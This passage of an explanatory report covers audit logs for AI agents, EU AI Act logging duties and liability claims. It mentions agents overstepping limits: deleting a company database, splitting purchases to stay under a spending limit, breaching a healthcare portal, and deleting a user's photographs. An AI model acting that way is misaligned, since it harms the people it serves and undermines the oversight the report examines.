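To investigate the leaked email, the auditor needs the message and the customer records behind it. The log must therefore hold a second copy of the information that leaked, and the company must protect that copy for as long as it keeps the log. This conflicts with the principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't work out a solution.

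Agent Flight Recorder limits what an auditor can read by keeping only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the main log. It encrypts the full content and stores it separately, with a different key for each entry. An auditor investigating 3 entries out of 1,000 can receive the keys to those 3 without being able to read the full content of the others.

This protection depends on the company's cooperation. The keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every entry in the batch. Deleting the key for one entry also doesn't permanently erase that customer's data, because the company could recreate the key from the batch key. If the company loses the encrypted content, the hashes still prove that the entries existed, but the content can't be recovered from them.

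Fuller logs are also an attractive target for intruders. AgentTrace can record the headers of an agent's web requests, which often contain passwords or access tokens. Someone who stole the log might be able to use them to enter the systems it describes. Developers can remove these secrets before saving an entry, but only if they know where to look for them.

Storage is a smaller problem if the log contains only actions. Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per entry in its tests, so a run of 200 actions would take about 100 kilobytes. Saving everything the model received can take far more space, because the scaffold often sends the whole conversation again at each step. With an average input of 400 kilobytes, 200 steps would fill 80 megabytes. Saving only the new text at each step would avoid most of that storage.

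### Whether the five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that accountability requires all five conditions. Their argument is convincing for the kind of verdict they define, in which an outsider can check what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and which component was responsible. Each condition supplies a part of that verdict that the others can't. But Nian and colleagues don't formally prove that the list is complete, and future agents may need further conditions.

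People can still hold a company accountable without such a verdict. Replit's chief executive accepted responsibility before anyone had established why the agent deleted the database. A company could also promise to compensate customers for any leak its agents cause, whichever component failed. It would still need a good log to prevent the next leak.

The five conditions are not sufficient. Suppose the log of the leaked email meets all of them and shows that a check blocked the first draft, a manager approved the second, and the only relevant rule required this approval. The auditor can then conclude that the agent complied, even though a customer's private information reached the wrong person.

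The manager may have approved the email without reading it, or may have had 200 others to approve that morning. The company may have given the agent access to records it didn't need. The log could help establish some of these facts, for example by showing how quickly the manager responded, but somebody still has to decide what care the manager and the company owed the customer. That person also needs access to the log, which normally belongs to the company under investigation.

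## European law on AI logs and liability

Two European laws deal with parts of this problem. The AI Act requires companies to log what certain AI systems do and to keep the logs. The revised Product Liability Directive helps people harmed by a product get evidence from its manufacturer. Neither law was written specifically for agents.

### What companies must record

The AI Act's main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider develops such a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If the university buys an agent that sorts job applications, the agent's developer is the provider and the university is the deployer.

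According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for an agent that sorts job applications, and it doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

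Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers (aai-institute, *Record-Keeping*).

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, days before many were due to begin. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

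The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for some products if other European law protects people equally well. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments don't specify whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant change. Developers often replace models, so the answer could determine how many older agents stay exempt.

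One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in June 2026. A European companion standard, whose draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had only reached the consultation stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of the international standard, which would leave companies less than six months before the first duties apply.

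### What the Act leaves open for agents

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, not on how independently it acts. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The laboratory's purchasing agent probably falls outside them, even though it can spend money without anyone watching, and so does an ordinary coding agent with access to a live database.

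A provider in one of the listed areas may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. The European Union's 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that inspection bodies use when they apply for official recognition.

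A customer can turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one by using it for a new purpose. If the university used its purchasing agent to sort job applications, the university would take on the provider's duties. The original developer would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the agent must not be turned into a high-risk system.

Article 12 doesn't settle which events a high-risk agent must log. A conventional program that ranks job applications may need to record only each application and its score, but an agent might also search the web for the applicant, write to a referee and draft the rejection. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. If a recruiter approves 200 of the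 agent's rejections in ten minutes, a log of the approvals shows 200 human decisions, though also recording which applications the recruiter opened might show that no real review took place.

No court has ruled on that reading of Article 12, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The Commission must issue guidelines on the logging requirement and on deployers' duties, which could answer some of these questions.

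Article 12 doesn't mention an agent's written reasoning either. A provider could argue that reasoning is not an event. A regulator could reply that a line such as "two orders of €390 stay under the limit" helps identify a risk, which is one of the log's purposes. The regulator's argument seems stronger when the only warning is in the reasoning.

The Act also barely addresses agents from different companies that work together. Suppose a university's agent asks a testing company's agent for an applicant's results and receives somebody else's. The university's log shows the question and the wrong answer, but the testing company has the record of how the mistake happened. The amended Article 25 requires a provider to have a written agreement with suppliers whose models, tools or services are part of its system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs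 to comply. This requirement would apply to the supplier of the model behind the university's agent, but perhaps not to an independent company whose agent the system only contacts.

### Who can demand the log

The European Union's amendments allow the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it. The office can also inspect the company's premises, copy its records, appoint outside experts and require the company to retain data. If a company refuses, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day.

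These powers cover only some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems and most deployers. If one company built both the job-application agent and its model, the AI Office would supervise that company while a national authority supervised the university. An investigator might need logs from both the company and the university.

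Articles 12 and 19 give a rejected applicant no right to see the log. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can request documentation through the national authority, which must get it from the company if necessary. The applicant would therefore depend on such a body taking up the case, or on rights under other laws.

### A claim over deleted photographs

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives some injured people a more direct way to get the evidence. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The previous directive still covers older products.

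Only individuals can claim compensation under the new directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not for work. The laboratory could not use it to recover the €780 it spent on pumps, and neither could a company whose agent deleted a business database use it to recover its losses. Both would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law.

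Suppose Ana asks an AI agent on her home computer to delete duplicate photographs. Afterwards her whole collection is gone, and a recovery firm charges her €1,800 to restore most of it. She sues the agent's manufacturer. To win, she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

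Ana knows much less than the manufacturer about how the agent works. Mondaq, a legal publisher, describes this imbalance as a long-standing obstacle to such claims. Under the directive, she must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her request to the agent, the empty folder and the invoice should be enough. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a log of several thousand entries.

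**With a complete log**, the court can see what happened, which may help either side. If the log shows that the agent deleted the whole folder without comparing any files, Ana has strong evidence of a defect and of its effect. If it shows that the agent warned that it was about to delete everything and somebody confirmed this from Ana's account, the manufacturer can argue that the agent worked properly or that Ana was at fault. The court can reduce or refuse compensation if her fault contributed to the loss. She could still argue that a safe agent would have moved the photographs to a recycle bin first.

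**With a partial log**, the reason for the gap matters. Suppose the manufacturer produces the deletion command but no record of whether the agent asked for confirmation. If the court finds that the manufacturer is withholding that record, it must presume that the agent was defective. If the agent never recorded confirmations, the manufacturer has not withheld anything. The command still shows that the agent deleted the files, but Ana would have to prove that the agent was defective. She could argue that deleting a whole collection when asked about duplicates is an obvious malfunction, which also creates a presumption of a defect.

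**If Ana has no log**, her position again depends on whether one exists. If the manufacturer has a log and refuses to disclose it, the court must presume a defect. The court would probably presume the causal link too, because lost files are typical of a defect in how an agent deletes files. The manufacturer may rebut both presumptions, but that would be hard without disclosing the log.

If no log ever existed, the duty to disclose does not help Ana, because it covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. She could still rely on an obvious malfunction. Otherwise, she would have to show that technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, and that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court would then presume what she could not prove. Showing that likelihood would be difficult if another program or someone else in her household could equally well have deleted the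 photographs.

A manufacturer that keeps no log may therefore avoid a presumption that it would face for hiding one. This gives companies some reason to record less, although a manufacturer without a log also can't use one to show that Ana approved the deletion. A logging duty could reduce the advantage of keeping no log. If Ana's agent were high-risk, she could argue that the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule by not keeping a log, which can also create a presumption of a defect. The court would first have to accept that the rule was meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered.

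The liability law gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Under the AI law, even a provider with a logging duty may be able to delete the log after six months. If a high-risk agent caused harm in March 2028, the provider could lawfully have deleted its log by October 2028, well before a claim filed in 2030. An injured person should therefore ask the company to preserve the log as soon as possible.

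Ana doesn't need to work out which company's component failed before she can recover her money. If the agent's manufacturer and the supplier of its model are both liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to her. The companies can then argue about who should bear the cost, but they would need to work out which component caused the failure, a task AI models still do poorly.

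### Singapore and Australia

Other governments have so far mostly stated principles. A report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement among scientists on research priorities in AI safety. The auditability principle applies to agents in general, whereas the AI Act's logging duties depend on what the agent is for. The consensus has no legal force. It describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and leaves governments to decide who must pay for a particular harm.

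An Australian parliamentary committee addressed that question more directly in its final report of 24 November 2026. According to the business adviser Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the committee's Recommendation 22 is that when an agent does a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. Neely adds his own conclusion that businesses therefore need good records.

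### Accountability or paperwork

Neely argues for keeping logs in case a purchase is disputed. The other side will ask who authorised the agent, what its limits were and what it did. A company that starts keeping records only after the first complaint will have little to offer except the agent's own account. Neely would require detailed records once an agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers, but calls them "governance theatre" for an agent that only books meetings. By that test, the laboratory's purchasing agent should keep a full log, although the AI Act probably doesn't require one.

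Nian and colleagues go further, arguing that no agent system can be accountable without a log that meets their five conditions.

Two British parliamentary committees emphasise safeguards other than records. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says British AI regulation lacks, among other things, legal powers to examine models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, the power to stop a system, and redress for victims. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that no single body coordinates the many regulators, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Under these conditions, a company could keep perfect logs that no outsider ever reads.

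Events in Australia support this concern. An OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's logs could not help Australian officials who didn't know about the breach. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

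A logging duty achieves little by itself, as the sceptics argue, but the European laws also provide some of the access and power that they consider necessary. The AI Office can demand records and punish a refusal, and a court can presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. It is less certain that the authorities will have the necessary expertise. The European Union's amendments provide for adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the budget, and cite delays in setting up national authorities as another reason for postponing the duties. An authority without staff who can read an agent's log may have to rely on the company's explanation of it.

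These weaknesses are better reasons to strengthen the authorities than to drop the logging duties. Even an inspector with every legal power can't recover an event that nobody recorded, and Ana's right to disclosure helps her most when a log exists.
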